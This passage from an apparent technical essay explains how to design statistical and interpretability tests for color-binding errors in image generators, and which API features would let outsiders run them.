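$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of this size. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.06, the formula gives 373 pictures per condition. Rounding to about 375 makes 1,500 in all, which would cost about $317 at GPT Image 2's listed price of $0.211 for a high-quality square picture.

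The formula assumes independent pictures, so 375 pictures of a banana and a strawberry wouldn't be suitable, because that pair might happen to be difficult. It would be better to use 375 different pairs of objects, each once in every condition. Forty objects with typical colors make 780 possible pairs, although the tester would have to exclude pairs whose objects share a typical color.

The most interesting result would be an order effect that appears only with unusual colors. Habit can hide contamination when the banana is supposed to be yellow. Suppose the error rate is 6% for unusual colors with the banana second, and 2% in the other three conditions. Showing that the order effect differs between typical and unusual colors would then take about 565 pictures per condition, because the comparison combines the random variation of all four.

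Even if the measured error rates are equal, the true rates could differ by less than four points. If the generator makes almost no errors in any condition, the design can't distinguish the mechanisms. The tester would then have to add objects or make them more alike until errors appear, which would also help show whether the generator makes such errors on harder prompts.

### Checking the tests on open models

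A signature is a hypothesis until researchers check it on models whose mechanisms they can examine. For the order test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 should make more errors on the second object, and fewer of those errors when researchers replace that object's vector with a clean one. If the pattern remains after the replacement, contamination of that vector doesn't cause it.

The test also has to come out negative on models that lack the mechanism. Janus-Pro has no CLIP encoder, so an identical order effect there would show that the effect isn't specific to CLIP. If the pattern appeared in four of five models with a mechanism and in one of five without it, finding it in a closed generator would favor that mechanism by about 4 to 1. This ratio would be very uncertain with so few models, especially since many share training data or components.

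Research on vision-language models, which interpret pictures rather than draw them, offers an example of this kind of calibration. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL search for a target, such as a green T, among other colored shapes. The model attended mainly to shapes that shared the target's color or form, which matches the pattern of errors expected from interference. When they trained models to list each object's coordinates one at a time, the binding errors disappeared.

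*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) similarly connects binding errors to internal codes for the objects' positions. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures the share of information about the pairings that a network keeps, and finds that it falls as scenes include more objects, colors and shapes. Neither shows that image generators fail for the same reasons. But these studies measure the errors and the internal states in the same model, which outside tests alone can't do.

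Testers can also check whether two generators fail on the same prompts. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure for this, error consistency, to compare image-recognition networks with people. It corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of prompts on which both generators succeed or both fail, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Suppose two generators each fail 40 of 400 prompts. If the failures were independent, they would share about four failures, and $\kappa$ would be 0. If they share 28, their outcomes match on 94% of the prompts, and $\kappa$ is 0.67.

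A high value can mean only that some prompts are hard for every generator, so the useful comparison is whether a closed generator's failures resemble Stable Diffusion's more than Janus-Pro's. Running the same generator twice gives a rough upper limit on the value, because its failures will differ somewhat by chance. Very good generators need harder prompts for this test, since at an error rate of 2%, 375 prompts produce only seven or eight failures.

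### What a company could reveal without releasing the weights

An API could give outsiders much better evidence without revealing the model's weights. OpenAI already provides some of this evidence, since its Responses API returns the rewritten prompt and developers can adjust how much planning Images 2.6 does before generating an image.

| Addition | Question it would help settle | What it would leave open |
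|---|---|---|
| A fixed random seed | Did changing one word change the color, or was it chance? | Which part of the generator responded to the word |
| The rewritten prompt | Did a rewriter simplify the task? | How the image model handles the user's own wording |
| A switch for planning and checking | How many errors do these steps prevent? | Why the image model makes the remaining errors |
| Token probabilities | Was the generator close to choosing the wrong color? | Why that color was likely |
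| Attention maps | Which words does each region draw on? | Whether that attention affects the picture |

Fixing the seed lets a tester swap the order of two objects in the prompt while keeping the generator's randomness the same, which makes small effects easier to detect. The seed sets the starting noise in a diffusion generator and the random draws that select tokens in an autoregressive one, although one changed token can still alter every token after it.

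Testers can give both the original prompt and its rewritten version to an open generator, such as Flux.1-dev, and compare the pictures. If the open generator fails only on the original, the rewriting was probably enough to prevent the error. The closed image model might have succeeded with the original prompt too, so an option to turn rewriting off would allow a better test.

A switch for planning and checking would work the same way. If a system put the wrong color on 2% of objects with the switch on and 20% with it off, most of its reliability would come from those steps. The company would need to confirm that the same image network draws in both settings and that "off" turns off both steps completely. Lowering the complexity setting in Images 2.6 may reduce the planning without removing it.

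Token probabilities could reveal near misses that don't appear in the finished picture. Suppose the prompt asks for a red apple and a green bag, and for one patch of the bag, the tokens for green have a combined probability of 70% and those for red have 25%. The generator will usually choose green, and the picture will look right. If a tester changes the apple to blue in the prompt and the 25% moves from red to blue, that would be good evidence that the apple's color is leaking into the bag. This test works only for systems that predict discrete tokens, and the company would also have to explain which tokens produce which colors.

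Attention maps come closest to the internal evidence researchers have for Stable Diffusion. They could show a region of a green bag attending strongly to the word "red", even in a correct picture. But they can't show whether the vector for "bag" already contains red. To find out whether the attention affects the color, someone would have to block it and generate the picture again, which a company could do for outsiders on its own servers.
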